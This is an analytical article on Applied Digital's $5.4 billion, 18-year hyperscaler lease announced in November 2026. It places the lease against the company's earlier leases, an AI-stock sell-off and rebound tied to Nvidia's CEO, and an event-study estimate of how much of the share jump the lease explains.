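# Applied Digital's share price surge after its $5.4 billion data center lease of November 2026

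## Applied Digital and the terms of the lease

Applied Digital, based in Dallas, Texas, builds data centers and leases them to cloud computing companies. It dates from 2021, and its shares trade on the Nasdaq under the symbol APLD. On 23 November 2026 it announced an 18-year lease, worth about $5.4 billion in rent, with a tenant it did not name. Its shares rose about 26% that morning, to $14.44, while AI stocks were generally recovering from a sell-off. How much of that rise the lease can explain depends partly on what it commits each side to and how it compares with the leases investors already knew about.

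Applied Digital supplies the building, electricity and cooling, and the tenant installs its own computers. Most of the company's tenants are hyperscalers, companies that run cloud computing on a very large scale, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. The exception is CoreWeave, the best known of the neoclouds, which are newer companies that rent out AI chips over the internet. Hyperscalers also build their own data centers, so they are Applied Digital's competitors as well as its customers.

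### From bitcoin miners to cloud companies

The company started out hosting bitcoin miners, which run specialized computers around the clock to earn new coins. Electricity is their main running cost, so they look for hosts with space and plenty of cheap power. Applied Digital's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to the US securities regulator for the fiscal year to 31 May 2026, lists one remaining crypto-mining customer, with about a year and a half left on its contract. The company hosts crypto mining at two sites in North Dakota, in Jamestown (106 megawatts, or MW) and Ellendale (180 MW), and expects this business to matter less and less.

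Applied Digital's skill at finding sites with a lot of power carried over from hosting miners to AI. The company sees getting electricity and a grid connection ahead of demand as the main constraint on new data centers, and it had spent years doing this for miners when cloud companies began to need the same thing. Several other former mining hosts, including IREN, TeraWulf, Cipher Digital and Hut 8, saw the same opportunity and now compete with it. The mining buildings were harder to reuse, because AI chips are packed closely together and need liquid cooling, and cloud customers expect backup for the power and cooling systems. So the company put up new buildings, the first of them in Ellendale, where it already had a mining site.

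A cloud business also complicates Applied Digital's accounts. The company used to run it directly as a small neocloud, renting space in other firms' data centers and selling access to the computers it kept there. In May 2026 it moved the business into a separately listed company, ChronoScale, through a combination with Ekso Bionics, an exoskeleton maker that ChronoScale now plans to sell. But Applied Digital (2026) put its remaining stake in ChronoScale at about 96% in its July results, and it still includes ChronoScale's figures in its own.

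The November announcement concerns Applied Digital's AI data center leasing business, most of whose income is still to come. The first building opened in October 2025 with about 100 MW. At the end of May 2026, that was still roughly all the capacity earning rent, out of 1,410 MW under lease. For now, the company is mainly spending money to build sites for tenants who have signed leases but not yet moved in.

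### How the leases work

The industry measures these leases in megawatts of critical IT load rather than in floor space. Critical IT load is the electric power available to the tenant's computers, excluding cooling and other overhead. It is much lower than the power a site draws from the grid. In June 2026 Applied Digital (2026) reported 1.4 gigawatts (GW) of contracted critical IT load across its campuses, against about 2.15 GW of grid-connected power. Comparing one company's critical load with another's total power is therefore badly misleading.

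The $5.4 billion in the November announcement is contracted revenue, which is the total rent due over the base term (the period the tenant has committed to), before discounting or subtracting costs. Under the leases that Applied Digital signed before November, the base term is about 15 years, and the tenant can usually renew three times for five years each, though only twice at the Polaris Forge 2 campus. The company also tends to publish a much larger total that assumes every tenant takes every renewal. A hyperscaler that no longer wants a building in the 2040s can leave at the end of the base term, and Applied Digital would then not receive the renewal rent included in that total.

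The tenant has far less freedom during the base term. In its 10-K, Applied Digital describes all the leases it had signed by then as take-or-pay, meaning the tenant owes rent whether or not it uses the space. They are also non-cancellable, so a tenant that left for its own convenience would owe the full remaining value of the contract. These terms give Applied Digital strong protection against one risk, that demand for AI computing falls and tenants change their minds.

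A take-or-pay clause offers little protection if the tenant can't pay or the building isn't ready. Applied Digital lists construction delays and late lease starts among the risks to its business. It has also guaranteed the obligations of the subsidiaries that hold the CoreWeave leases, so it too would be liable if they failed to deliver at those sites.

### What the company announced on 23 November

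*Applied Digital Stock Surges 26%* (International Business Times, 2026) gives the fullest account of the announced terms. The tenant, described by Applied Digital as a tier-one, investment-grade hyperscaler, is leasing 150 MW of critical IT load for 18 years. (Investment grade means a credit rating of BBB- or Baa3 or higher, which signals a low risk of default.) The lease brings in about $5.4 billion over this base term. If the tenant uses every renewal option, the lease runs for 33 years and brings in about $12.7 billion in total.

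Rent averages $300 million a year over the base term. The 15 renewal years add $7.3 billion, or nearly $490 million a year, so the total with renewals assumes that the tenant will pay much more per year in the later decades. The lease that Applied Digital announced in June for its Delta Forge 2 campus is similar, with $5.2 billion for the first 15 years and another $7.5 billion for the next 15. Much of the value quoted for "all renewals" therefore comes from the most distant years, which no tenant has committed to.

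Applied Digital said that the new lease has better pricing and terms than its earlier ones. The published numbers fit the pricing claim, since the average rent is about $2 million per megawatt a year, compared with about $1.65 million at Delta Forge 2. The longer base term also makes the total larger. At the same average rent, a 15-year lease would have come to $4.5 billion.

The company expects to start handing over the capacity in the first half of 2028, depending on development milestones, utility arrangements and regulatory approvals. Applied Digital says its standard design takes about 14 to 18 months to build at this size, so construction starting at the announcement would finish between late January and late May 2028. That would leave little time for a delayed permit or transformer. The company plans to pay for the first stage of construction with equity, partly from Macquarie Asset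 Management, and to borrow after that.

The new lease is probably take-or-pay, but this has not been confirmed. All of Applied Digital's earlier leases are take-or-pay, and the company used the term in its announcements of both the May and June deals. However, the 10-K that describes all its leases this way predates the November lease, and International Business Times did not use the term in its account of the new deal.

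The location is also unknown. One article placed the new capacity at Polaris Forge 1, the company's campus in Ellendale, but another reported that the company's release named no campus, and International Business Times gave none for the lease either. Polaris Forge 1 is also doubtful because CoreWeave has already leased all 400 MW of the contracted capacity there. Applied Digital has room to expand at some of its existing campuses, so an extra building in Ellendale is possible, but the published terms don't mention one.

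### How it compares with the earlier leases

Applied Digital signed its first two leases with CoreWeave on 28 May 2025. The table lists every deal from then until November 2026. It gives the signing date where the company has disclosed one and the announcement date otherwise. The last column adds up the contracted revenue.

| Date | Campus | Tenant, as the company describes it | Critical IT load | Base term | Contracted revenue | Running total |
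|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May and 28 August 2025 | Polaris Forge 1 | CoreWeave (three leases) | 400 MW | 15 years | $11.0 billion | $11.0 billion |
| 22 October 2025 | Polaris Forge 2 | US-based investment-grade hyperscaler | 200 MW | 15 years | $5.0 billion | $16.0 billion |
| 23 April 2026 | Delta Forge 1 | A new, high investment-grade hyperscaler | 300 MW | 15 years | $7.5 billion | $23.5 billion |
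| 20 May 2026 | Polaris Forge 3 | The same hyperscaler as at Delta Forge 1 | 300 MW | 15 years | $7.5 billion | $31.0 billion |
| 8 June 2026 | Delta Forge 2 | The same hyperscaler again | 210 MW | 15 years | $5.2 billion | $36.2 billion |
| 23 November 2026 | Not named | Tier-one, investment-grade hyperscaler | 150 MW | 18 years | $5.4 billion | $41.6 billion |

The running totals match what the company told investors. Applied Digital (2026) put its contracted revenue at more than $23 billion when it announced the Delta Forge 1 deal in April. Four weeks later, Applied Digital (2026) raised the figure to $31 billion with the addition of Polaris Forge 3. Delta Forge 2 brought it to about $36 billion in June, and the November lease brought it above $41 billion. The company's total including every renewal rose from $73 billion in May to $86 billion in June and about $100 billion in November.

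The leases in the table total 1,560 MW, but International Business Times reported more than 1.6 GW under contract after the November deal. The difference may come from how the company counts capacity. In the same 10-K, it reports both 1,410 MW of leased load and "approximately 1.5 GW" of load that is contracted and either operating or under construction.

Applied Digital announced three deals worth $20.2 billion within 46 days in the spring, all with one hyperscaler, and then no new data center lease for more than five months. The November lease ended that gap, which may have made it matter somewhat more to investors. It was more ordinary in size, adding about 15% to contracted revenue and 11% to contracted megawatts.

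The table leaves out options that could lead to further leases. Fierce Network's *Applied Digital pens $5B AI factory lease with unnamed hyperscaler* reported that in the October 2025 deal, the tenant at Polaris Forge 2 also obtained a right of first refusal over another 800 MW there. This gives the tenant first claim on that capacity if Applied Digital wants to lease it, but doesn't oblige the tenant to take any, and the company rightly counts none of it as contracted revenue.

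*Applied Digital (NASDAQ: APLD) Signs Its Biggest Lease Ever* (Scott, 2026) overstates the relative size of the $5.4 billion November deal by any ordinary comparison. The Delta Forge 1 and Polaris Forge 3 deals were worth $7.5 billion each, and Applied Digital announced each of them as a single lease. The November deal is also the smallest in the table by megawatts.

The claim might hold if contracts are counted individually. The 10-K shows that each of the $7.5 billion deals consists of two contracts. Applied Digital has not published how the rent divides between them, but an even split would make each contract worth $3.75 billion. The new lease would then be the company's most valuable single contract, slightly ahead of the $5.2 billion one at Delta Forge 2, but only because it runs three years longer. The Delta Forge 2 tenant pays more per year.

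Prior (2026), in *Applied Digital's (NASDAQ: APLD) $41 Billion Lease Portfolio*, put the amount due in the near term at $468 million, or about 1% of the $41 billion total. None of that comes from the November lease, because its tenant will not have a building to pay for until 2028.

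## The sell-off, the rally and the path of the shares

Applied Digital announced its lease on the Monday after one of the worst weeks for US stocks since the 2008 financial crisis. AI companies had led the fall. That morning Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, unexpectedly brought back the chief executive it had lost eleven days earlier, and AI stocks rose sharply. Applied Digital's shares fell steeply in the sell-off and rose steeply in the rally, so the 26% jump is hard to interpret without the price moves in the days before and after it.

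### A weak stock in early November

The shares were already far below their peak. Their highest close in the year to 13 November 2026 was $49.65, according to the stock-data site Equibles. *Applied Digital Is Down 33% in a Month* (Moadel, 2026) gives closes of $24.52 at the end of 2025 and $18.25 on 23 October 2026.

On 5 November, Applied Digital's shares fell from $15.97 at the open to $14.04 by 2:40 p.m., according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Applied Digital (APLD) Stock Falls 12.1% Today* (2026). CoreWeave and Cipher Digital hit one-year lows the same day. IREN, another former bitcoin miner, reported a quarterly net loss of $263 million, and its co-CEO, Daniel Roberts, told investors that capital markets had become more selective in the last few weeks. According to remarks from the call quoted in *IREN Sinks 15%, CoreWeave Tumbles 14% as Neocloud Stocks Backtrack Monday's Rally* (Moadel, 2026),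 people used to ask how big a contract was and now asked "whether it can be delivered, financed and run at a profit." Applied Digital faced the same question because it had $36 billion of contracts at that point and most of its buildings still to finish.

The shares then recovered to $16.95 by the close on 12 November. Swings of this size were common among AI infrastructure companies. Cipher, for example, had gained 17.7% on 2 November. AP's *US stocks surge after Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia’s CEO* (2026) describes AI stocks as prone to extreme reversals since the summer, sometimes from one hour to the next. A one-day move of 18% or 26% was therefore somewhat less extraordinary for Applied Digital than it would be for most companies.

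### Why AI stocks fell

Nvidia announced on Thursday 12 November that Jensen Huang, its co-founder and CEO, had resigned. According to The Straits Times' *US stocks rebound as Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia CEO* (2026), this followed revelations of extramarital affairs, including one with an alleged Chinese spy. Huang disputes the spying allegation. The S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, fell for seven trading days in a row through Friday 20 November, which puts the start of the streak on the day of the resignation.

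By the end of the sell-off, the S&P 500 was more than 10% below its October record, a fall usually called a correction. The Nasdaq Composite, which is weighted more heavily towards technology, had come close to a bear market, a fall of 20%. Most of the S&P 500's decline came in the last five days. AP reported that the following Monday's gain of 327 points recovered just over half of that week's loss, which implies a loss of roughly 8%.

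Nvidia's shares fell nearly 23% in the same week. Huang had been the AI industry's best-known promoter, and Thomas Martin, a portfolio manager at Globalt Investments, described him as "uniquely important to Nvidia and to the AI trade." The Straits Times reported that neocloud and data center shares sold off after his exit. Applied Digital's tenants fill its buildings with chips, and investors tend to trade shares across the supply chain together.

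The resignation can't explain the whole sell-off, because AI stocks had already plunged on 5 November. Investors were also worried about how much AI companies were borrowing and whether the returns would justify it. Interest rates added to the problem. The yield on 10-year US government bonds, a benchmark for corporate borrowing costs, stood at 4.92% on 20 November. Investors were also weighing a possible Federal Reserve rate rise in December, according to Xinhua's *US stocks surge as Nvidia's Huang reinstatement reignites AI trade* (2026). Over the weekend of 21–22 November, Elon Musk predicted that AI companies would run extremely short of cash in 2027, International Business Times reported.

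Politics was another worry. Democrats had swept the midterms, and investors feared that the new Congress and state legislatures would regulate AI more tightly.

Weak demand for AI seems to have mattered less. In the week of the steepest fall, Nvidia reported strong quarterly earnings and Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, made a very large stock market debut, but the selling continued. Applied Digital's take-or-pay leases protect it against weak demand, but they don't lower the cost of borrowing for construction.

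### Applied Digital's fall to $11.49

Applied Digital's shares fell 32% between the close on 12 November and the close on 20 November. On Friday 13 November they fell 5.8% to $15.97, after trading as low as $15.01. Prior (2026), in *AI Data Center Stocks Crater On Nebius Outlook And Nvidia Uncertainty*, attributed the slide in data center stocks partly to the outlook from Nebius, a neocloud, and partly to the trouble at Nvidia.

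*Applied Digital Is Down 41% This Year* (Moadel, 2026) reports that the shares were down 41% for the year by the afternoon of Monday 16 November. That works out at about $14.50 a share. They ended Thursday at about $13.98, slightly below $14.17, the lowest close of the year to 13 November.

Friday 20 November was much worse. The shares opened at $13.30, about 5% below Thursday's close. At 9:53 a.m. New York time they were down 8.1%, according to Sina Finance's *美国数据中心公司股价下跌，因人工智能板块抛售加剧* (2026). Hut 8 was down 6.7%, and Core Scientific, another data center company with roots in bitcoin mining, was down 6.2%. By 12:20 p.m. Applied Digital's price was $11.60, down 17% from Thursday's close. The 12.8% fall in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Applied Digital (APLD) Stock Falls 12.8% Today* (2026) is measured from the morning's opening price. The shares lost only another 11 cents before the market closed.

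Applied Digital fell 17.8% that day, while IREN fell 18.0% and Cipher 16.1%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *CoreWeave Falls to a One-Year Low as AI Infrastructure Sells Off* (2026). CoreWeave fell 12.0%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cipher Digital Breaks to a New Yearly Low at $5.44* (2026). All four fell sharply, so investors were probably selling AI infrastructure companies as a group rather than reacting to something specific to Applied Digital.

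Digital Realty, a large real estate investment trust and an older kind of data center landlord, fell less. At 3:20 p.m. it was down 5.1% from its opening price, while Applied Digital was down 13.3% from its own, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Digital Realty Trust (DLR) Stock Falls 5.1% Today* (2026). Digital Realty already collects rent on a large portfolio, whereas Applied Digital still has to build most of what it has leased. That difference is consistent with the worry about borrowing, though one afternoon's prices are weak evidence for it.

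### Monday 23 November

Stocks looked likely to recover somewhat even without Huang. Before the market opened on Monday, and before Nvidia's news, stock index futures already pointed to an end to the losing streak. But South Korea's main index had fallen 3.3% that day, partly because of its large AI-related companies, so there is no good way to tell how big the rebound would have been.

Then Nvidia announced that its board had voted unanimously to reinstate Huang with immediate effect. Few investors can have expected this, because the board had rejected his offer to return less than a week earlier. President Trump told CNBC that his own intervention had been very important in persuading the board. Nvidia's shares were up 27% before regular trading began at 9:30 a.m., and they finished the day up 31.5%, their biggest daily gain since May 2003. Most of that rise therefore came before Applied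 Digital's shares started regular trading.

Applied Digital's lease was public by 10:03 a.m., when Seyfferth (2026) first reported it in *Applied Digital vermietet Rechenzentrum für 5,4 Mrd. Dollar* on the German site Dr. Web. The article was last updated at 10:24 a.m., and its headline reports a 23% rise in the shares. It isn't clear whether the lease news came out before or after Nvidia's, but investors had both pieces of news within about half an hour of the open.

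The shares traded at $14.44 at about 10:13 a.m., up $2.95 from Friday's close. The gain added about $890 million to the company's market value, bringing it to $4.37 billion. Nearly 14 million shares had already traded, almost two-thirds of the daily average over the previous three months.

Applied Digital's shares were up 26% in the morning but closed up about 20%, at roughly $13.80. The wider market kept its gains, with the Nasdaq Composite up about 6% in the morning and 6.5% at the close. Nvidia also ended the day near its morning level. The 20% figure is the fairer one to compare with other companies' closing gains.

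The table shows how companies and indexes ended the day. The figures come from AP, The Straits Times and Xinhua, except for Applied Digital's approximate gain, which comes from Scott.

| Company or index | Business | Change on 23 November |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | AI chips | +31.5% |
| CoreWeave | Neocloud, tenant of Applied Digital | +22.3% |
| Dell | Servers and computers | over +20% |
| Applied Digital | Data center leasing | about +20% |
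| Micron | Memory chips | about +19% |
| Marvell | Chips | +18.4% |
| Intel | Chips | +16.3% |
| Semiconductor index | Chip companies | +14% |
| Oracle | Cloud computing and software | +12.3% |
| GE Vernova | Power equipment | +8.2% |
| Caterpillar | Construction machinery | +7.2% |
| Meta | Social media and AI | +6.6% |
| Nasdaq Composite | Technology-heavy index | +6.5% |
| Alphabet | Google's parent company | +6.3% |
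| S&P 500 | Large US companies | +4.7% |
| Amazon | Online retail and cloud computing | +3.5% |
| Dow Jones Industrial Average | 30 large US companies | +3.0% |

Very large companies that could plausibly rent from Applied Digital, such as Amazon and Alphabet, gained much less than the chipmakers and the neocloud. They have big businesses outside AI, so investors' mood about AI affects their shares less. GE Vernova and Caterpillar, which sell equipment to data center builders, also rose, after falling nearly 13% and 15% the week before.

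Oracle is a partial exception because it also announced that it had all the funding it needed to supply computing power to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Borrowing was one of the market's main worries, so the announcement probably helped Oracle's shares, but Huang's return makes it hard to say by how much. For the same reason, it is hard to say how much the lease helped Applied Digital's shares.

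CoreWeave rose slightly more than Applied Digital on Monday, after falling less on Friday. Over the two days, CoreWeave gained about 8%, while Applied Digital ended about 1% below its Thursday close.

Short sellers may have added to Applied Digital's rise. They borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. If the price jumps, some buy quickly to limit their losses, which pushes it up further. In mid-November, short sellers had bet against 61.4 million Applied Digital shares, or 20.3% of the total, according to Equibles. That is a large share, and a surprise as big as Huang's return can force short sellers to buy. But the mid-November figure doesn't show how many of them bought back shares that Monday.

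### Tuesday's reversal and early December

AI stocks lost part of their gains the next day. By midday on Tuesday 24 November, IREN was down 15%, CoreWeave 14%, Nebius 13% and Nvidia 8%. Moadel attributed the declines to traders taking profits after a sharp one-day bounce, along with worries about interest rates and sanctions on Iran. The selling was concentrated in technology. The Nasdaq 100, an index of the largest companies on the Nasdaq, was down 2.7%, while the Dow was slightly up.

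Applied Digital fell about 11% to close at $12.22. The table shows its share price over the four trading days. The closes for Thursday and Monday are calculated from reported percentage changes. Thursday's should be accurate to within a few cents and Monday's to within about ten cents.

| Time | Share price | Compared with Thursday's close | Compared with Friday's close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday 19 November, close | about $13.98 | | |
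| Friday 20 November, open | $13.30 | −5% | |
| Friday 20 November, 12:20 p.m. | $11.60 | −17% | |
| Friday 20 November, close | $11.49 | −18% | |
| Monday 23 November, about 10:13 a.m. | $14.44 | +3% | +26% |
| Monday 23 November, close | about $13.80 | −1% | +20% |
| Tuesday 24 November, close | $12.22 | −13% | +6% |

At $14.44, the shares had roughly recovered Friday's loss. The 26% rise started from a lower price than the 18% fall, and a share that falls 17.8% has to gain almost 22% to get back to where it was. Someone who bought Applied Digital at Thursday's close was about 3% ahead at the Monday morning price and slightly behind by the end of the day.

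The shares lost $4.48 between 13 and 20 November. By Monday's close they had regained a little over half of that, and the S&P 500 had regained a similar share of its own loss. By Tuesday's close Applied Digital's shares had kept only about a sixth of the $4.48, which left the company worth about $220 million more than on Friday, compared with the $890 million gain of Monday morning.

Applied Digital's shares fell 14% in the Tuesday-to-Tuesday week that included the lease announcement, according to Scott, and CoreWeave's fell 15%. Over the month to Tuesday afternoon, Applied Digital's shares fell 33%, CoreWeave's 22% and IREN's 48%, according to Moadel.

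Prior reported on 5 December that Applied Digital's shares had fallen about 46% over the past year, compared with 26% for the median company in its industry group. The comparison is not very informative, because the group is "IT Consulting and Other Services" and Applied Digital mainly leases buildings. International Business Times had put the 12-month loss at about 52% when the shares traded at $14.44. The difference between the two figures does not show whether the shares recovered after 24 November, because each figure starts from a different day in late 2025, when the price was also changing quickly.

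## How much of the rise the lease explains

The lease probably explains only a small part of the rise. Applied Digital's shares closed about 20% higher on 23 November, when the Nasdaq Composite gained 6.5%. A share that normally moves two and a half times as much as the Nasdaq would have gained about 16% without any news of its own, so the lease would explain about 4 percentage points. CoreWeave and Nebius, two neoclouds whose shares often move with Applied Digital's, gained about 22%, and by that comparison the lease explains none of the rise. Both estimates are rough, because investors learned of the lease and of Huang's return on the same morning.

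### The market model

Economists separate company news from market moves with a method called an event study. They estimate how a share would have moved on an ordinary day, given what the market did, and treat the rest of the move as the effect of the news. The economist Craig MacKinlay described the standard version in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (1997). It relies on the market model:

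abnormal return = R − (α + β × Rm)

R is the share's return on the day (the percentage change in its price), and Rm is the return on a market index. β (beta) is the share's sensitivity to the index. A share with a beta of 2 tends to rise 2% when the index rises 1% and fall 2% when it falls 1%. α (alpha) is the share's average return on days when the index doesn't move. The part in brackets is the return predicted from the market's move, and the abnormal return is what remains after subtracting it from R.

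Researchers usually estimate alpha and beta from several months of daily returns before the event, so that the news can't affect the estimate of normal returns. Most studies then average the abnormal returns of many companies that had similar news. Unrelated events raise some of those companies' share prices and lower others, so their effects tend to cancel out. A study of one company on one day can't average out these effects.

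For Applied Digital on 23 November, R is about 20% and Rm is 6.51%. Setting alpha to zero does little harm. The shares had lost about half their value over the previous year, and a share that halves in a year falls by an average of only about 0.3% per trading day. With a beta of 2.5, the calculation is:

20% − (0 + 2.5 × 6.51%) = 20% − 16.3% = 3.7%

Applied Digital was worth about $3.5 billion at Friday's close, so an abnormal return of 3.7% comes to about $130 million. The result depends heavily on beta, as the table shows.

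| Beta | Predicted rise | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 6.5% | 13.5% |
| 1.5 | 9.8% | 10.2% |
| 2.0 | 13.0% | 7.0% |
| 2.5 | 16.3% | 3.7% |
| 3.0 | 19.5% | 0.5% |
| 3.5 | 22.8% | −2.8% |

If the shares have a beta of about 3.1, the Nasdaq's gain accounts for the whole rise. A negative abnormal return would mean that the shares rose less than expected from their usual relationship with the market.

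The estimated effect of the lease is larger at the morning price. International Business Times credited the lease in its headline for a 26% rise, and put the Nasdaq's gain at about 6%. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Nvidia surges 30% after Jensen Huang reinstated as CEO*, put the Nasdaq's gain at 7% at about 10:21 a.m., roughly eight minutes after the $14.44 quote. With a beta of 2.5, the expected rise is 15% to 17.5%, which leaves an abnormal return of 8 to 11 percentage points.

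If that excess was a reaction to the lease, investors had reversed more than half of it by the close, when Applied Digital's gain had shrunk from 26% to 20%. The wider rally faded a little too. Nvidia was up as much as 36.6% during the day, according to CNA's *Wall Street jumps back as Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia CEO* (2026), and finished up 31.5%. But the Nasdaq gave back at most half a point between 10:21 a.m. and the close, which explains little more than one point of Applied Digital's six-point decline.

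### Which beta to use

Applied Digital's own trading suggests that a beta of 2.5 is not too high. The shares rose 6.9% on 19 October, while the Nasdaq 100 rose 1.3%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Applied Digital Led the Market on October 19, Closing Up 6.93%* (2026). That is about 5.5 times the index's gain. On the afternoon of 24 November, the shares were down 11% and the Nasdaq 100 about 2.4%, a ratio of 4.6. With betas that high, the predicted rise on 23 November would have been 30% or more, and the abnormal return around −10% or lower.

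These ratios probably overstate beta. Dividing the stock's move on one day by the index's move attributes the stock's whole move to the market, including any part caused by the company's own news. The days are also unrepresentative. For example, 24/7 Wall St. wrote about 19 October because Applied Digital had the largest gain of the 385 stocks it was tracking. An estimate that included quiet days would be lower.

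A full week is a somewhat better guide. In the week to 20 November, Applied Digital's shares fell 28%, about three and a half times the S&P 500's fall of roughly 8%. Applying that ratio to the S&P 500's 4.7% gain on Monday predicts a rise of 16% to 17%. Using the Nasdaq with a beta of 2.5 gives almost the same answer; that beta is lower because the Nasdaq moves more than the S&P 500. Five days is still a very small sample, but Monday's rally largely reversed that week's losses, so the two periods are reasonably comparable.

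A single beta is unlikely to fit a day like 23 November well, because beta describes how a share moves with the whole index on average. Huang's return mattered most to companies that depend on Nvidia, and the Nasdaq Composite contains many companies that have little to do with AI. CoreWeave and Nebius rose about 3.4 times as much as the index. If Applied Digital had been equally sensitive that day, the rally alone would have lifted it by about 22%, more than it gained.

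### Comparing Applied Digital with neoclouds

Another approach is to compare Applied Digital directly with similar companies instead of the index. CoreWeave is an obvious choice because its shares react to the same worries about AI spending and borrowing. The table compares the two at three points. The figures for Tuesday use prices that Moadel reported, with CoreWeave's earlier closes calculated from its percentage changes.

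| Time | Applied Digital | CoreWeave | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 November, about 10:13 a.m. | +25.7% | +23.1% | +2.6 points |
| 23 November, close | about +20% | +22.3% | about −2 points |
| 24 November, about 3 p.m. | +7% | about +7% | about 0 |

All three rows measure the change from Friday's close. Applied Digital led CoreWeave in the morning but trailed it by the close. By Tuesday afternoon, the two companies had kept similar gains, although only Applied Digital had added $5.4 billion of contracted revenue.

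The result for Nebius is similar. *Jensen Huang's Return To Nvidia Triggers Neocloud Surge* (Scott, 2026) reported a gain of nearly 22% on Monday, though its dollar figures imply nearly 23%. At midday on Tuesday, Nebius was about 5% above its Friday close. Broader technology funds gained much less on Monday. One tracking S&P 500 technology companies rose almost 8%, and one tracking the Nasdaq 100 rose close to 6%. Applied Digital's rise therefore looks ordinary compared with those of neoclouds, though large compared with those of technology companies in general.

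Under the market model, the lease also explains none of the rise if the event window, the period over which a study measures returns, includes Tuesday. The Nasdaq 100 was up about 3.5% from Friday's close by Tuesday afternoon. With a beta of 2.5, the model predicts a gain of nearly 9% for Applied Digital, about two percentage points more than the stock's actual gain. A longer window gives investors more time to assess the lease, but the returns then also reflect Tuesday's worries about interest rates and Iran.

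Subtracting CoreWeave's return assumes that the two shares normally move by the same amount. Their recent record is mixed:

- On the morning of 13 November, both were down about 10%, according to Prior.
- On 20 November, Applied Digital fell about 1.5 times as much as CoreWeave.
- On the afternoon of 24 November, its fall was only about 0.9 times as large.

Applying the last two ratios to CoreWeave's 22.3% gain predicts a rise of 19% to 33% for Applied Digital. The lower figure leaves about one percentage point for the lease to explain, and the higher one implies that the shares rose much less than expected. So even after allowing for these differences in sensitivity, the figures don't support the idea that the lease caused most of the rise.

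### Problems with the comparison

CoreWeave is an awkward benchmark because it is also Applied Digital's tenant. It accounted for about 30% of Applied Digital's contracted revenue before the new lease, and its bonds were yielding more than 17% in mid-November, suggesting that investors saw a serious risk of default. Moadel reported that CoreWeave's shares and bonds both jumped on the Nvidia news. A stronger CoreWeave makes Applied Digital's rent safer, which probably explains part of Applied Digital's gain. It is right to subtract that part because it has nothing to do with the new lease.

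A more serious problem is that Huang's return may have helped neoclouds more than their landlord, Applied Digital. In mid-November Prior, citing the news site The Information, reported that Nvidia was expected to cut back on AI investments and credit guarantees after Huang left. That would hurt companies that rely on Nvidia's money, particularly IREN, because Nvidia was a $3.4 billion customer. When Huang returned, according to Scott, traders bet that Nvidia would continue to support neoclouds. Applied Digital depends on this support less directly, mostly through CoreWeave.

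So Applied Digital might have gained much less than 22% without the lease. If it would have gained 15% that day anyway, the lease added about five points, even though the shares rose less than CoreWeave's. This is the best argument that the lease contributed to the rise, and a comparison with two neoclouds can't rule it out.

The lease is less likely to have accounted for half of the rise. If it had, Applied Digital would have gained only about 10% without the lease, less than half as much as CoreWeave and Nebius. In two other rebounds that autumn, neither of which followed a new lease, its shares rose at least as much as those of similar companies. Prior (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Stocks Stage Sharp Rebound*, reported a gain of 8% for Applied Digital around 20 October, against 6% for both TeraWulf and IREN. On 3 November, one reading showed Applied Digital and IREN both up 9% and Nebius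 up 7%.

A larger group of data center landlords, such as TeraWulf, Cipher Digital and Hut 8, would be a better benchmark than two neoclouds. If their shares had risen by only about 10% on 23 November, the case that the lease drove Applied Digital's rise would be much stronger, but if they had risen by 20%, little of that rise would be left to attribute to the lease.

### Two pieces of news on one morning

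Researchers call an event confounded when other important news arrives in the same window. In *Event Studies in Management Research* (1997), Abagail McWilliams and Donald Siegel recommended short windows and described dropping companies that had other significant news at the same time. Dropping companies only works in a study of many leases, because dropping Applied Digital from a study of this lease alone would leave no data.

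Market-wide news is normally less of a problem because it also moves the index, but Huang's return lifted AI infrastructure companies far more than it lifted the Nasdaq. Subtracting the index's move, even multiplied by a beta of 2.5, therefore removes only part of that effect. Some or all of the remaining 3.7 points could be due to Huang's return rather than the lease.

A shorter window could help separate the effects of the lease and Nvidia's news if the two announcements came far enough apart. *数据中心基础设施企业Applied Digital股价涨幅扩大至15%* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, reported at 8:06 a.m. New York time, well before the market opened, that Applied Digital's gain had widened to 15%, and linked it to an agreement with a hyperscaler. If Nvidia's news came out after that, most of the 15% could be a reaction to the lease. Otherwise, the 15% could reflect both announcements, as the later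 figures could.

The order of the announcements isn't established, but even if the lease came first, the closing prices give some reason to doubt that it caused the whole 15% gain. Going from a 15% gain to a 20% gain takes a further rise of only about 4%. If the lease caused the whole 15%, Huang's return and the rest of the rally added just 4% to Applied Digital but about 22% to CoreWeave. More likely, the rally had already contributed to the 15%, or investors lost some of their early enthusiasm for the lease during the day. Prices before the open can also be unreliable, because few shares trade then and a small number of orders can move the price a long way.

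Exact release times and minute-by-minute share prices for Applied Digital and Nvidia would settle much of this question. If Applied Digital's shares jumped within minutes of its own announcement while Nvidia's stayed flat, that would be good evidence that the lease had an effect, but it wouldn't show how much of the jump lasted.

### How large the ordinary swings are

Even without Nvidia's news, an abnormal return of 3.7% would be hard to distinguish from chance. Scott counted 102 days in the past year on which Nebius's share price moved by more than 5%, or about 40% of trading days. If its daily returns followed a bell curve, their standard deviation (a measure of the typical size of a move) would be about 6%.

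Applied Digital's shares seem similarly volatile. If their standard deviation is also 6% and the market accounts for a third of the variance, the part of the daily move that the market doesn't explain would have a standard deviation of about 5%. An abnormal return would then need to be larger than about 10 points in either direction to be statistically significant by the usual standard. The estimate of 3.7 points is well short of that, and the morning's 8 to 11 points is borderline.

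The data fit a lease effect of anywhere from about −6 to +14 percentage points. This range rests on rough assumptions and doesn't include the uncertainty about beta or the effect of Huang's return. Because it includes zero, the 3.7% figure isn't enough to tell whether the lease raised the share price.

Applied Digital's shares can move sharply without a new lease, as they did in early November. On 2 November, they fell about 8% after the chief executive, Wes Cummins, said that roughly 800 MW of planned capacity still needed financing. The fall wasn't purely a reaction to his remark, since Nebius and CoreWeave lost about 6%. The next day, Applied Digital's shares rose 10.3%, from $16.22 to $17.88 (Williams, 2026, *Applied Digital (NASDAQ:APLD) Stock Price Up 10.3%*). Williams listed a rebound across AI infrastructure stocks among the reasons, but no new tenant.

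### How the shares reacted to earlier leases

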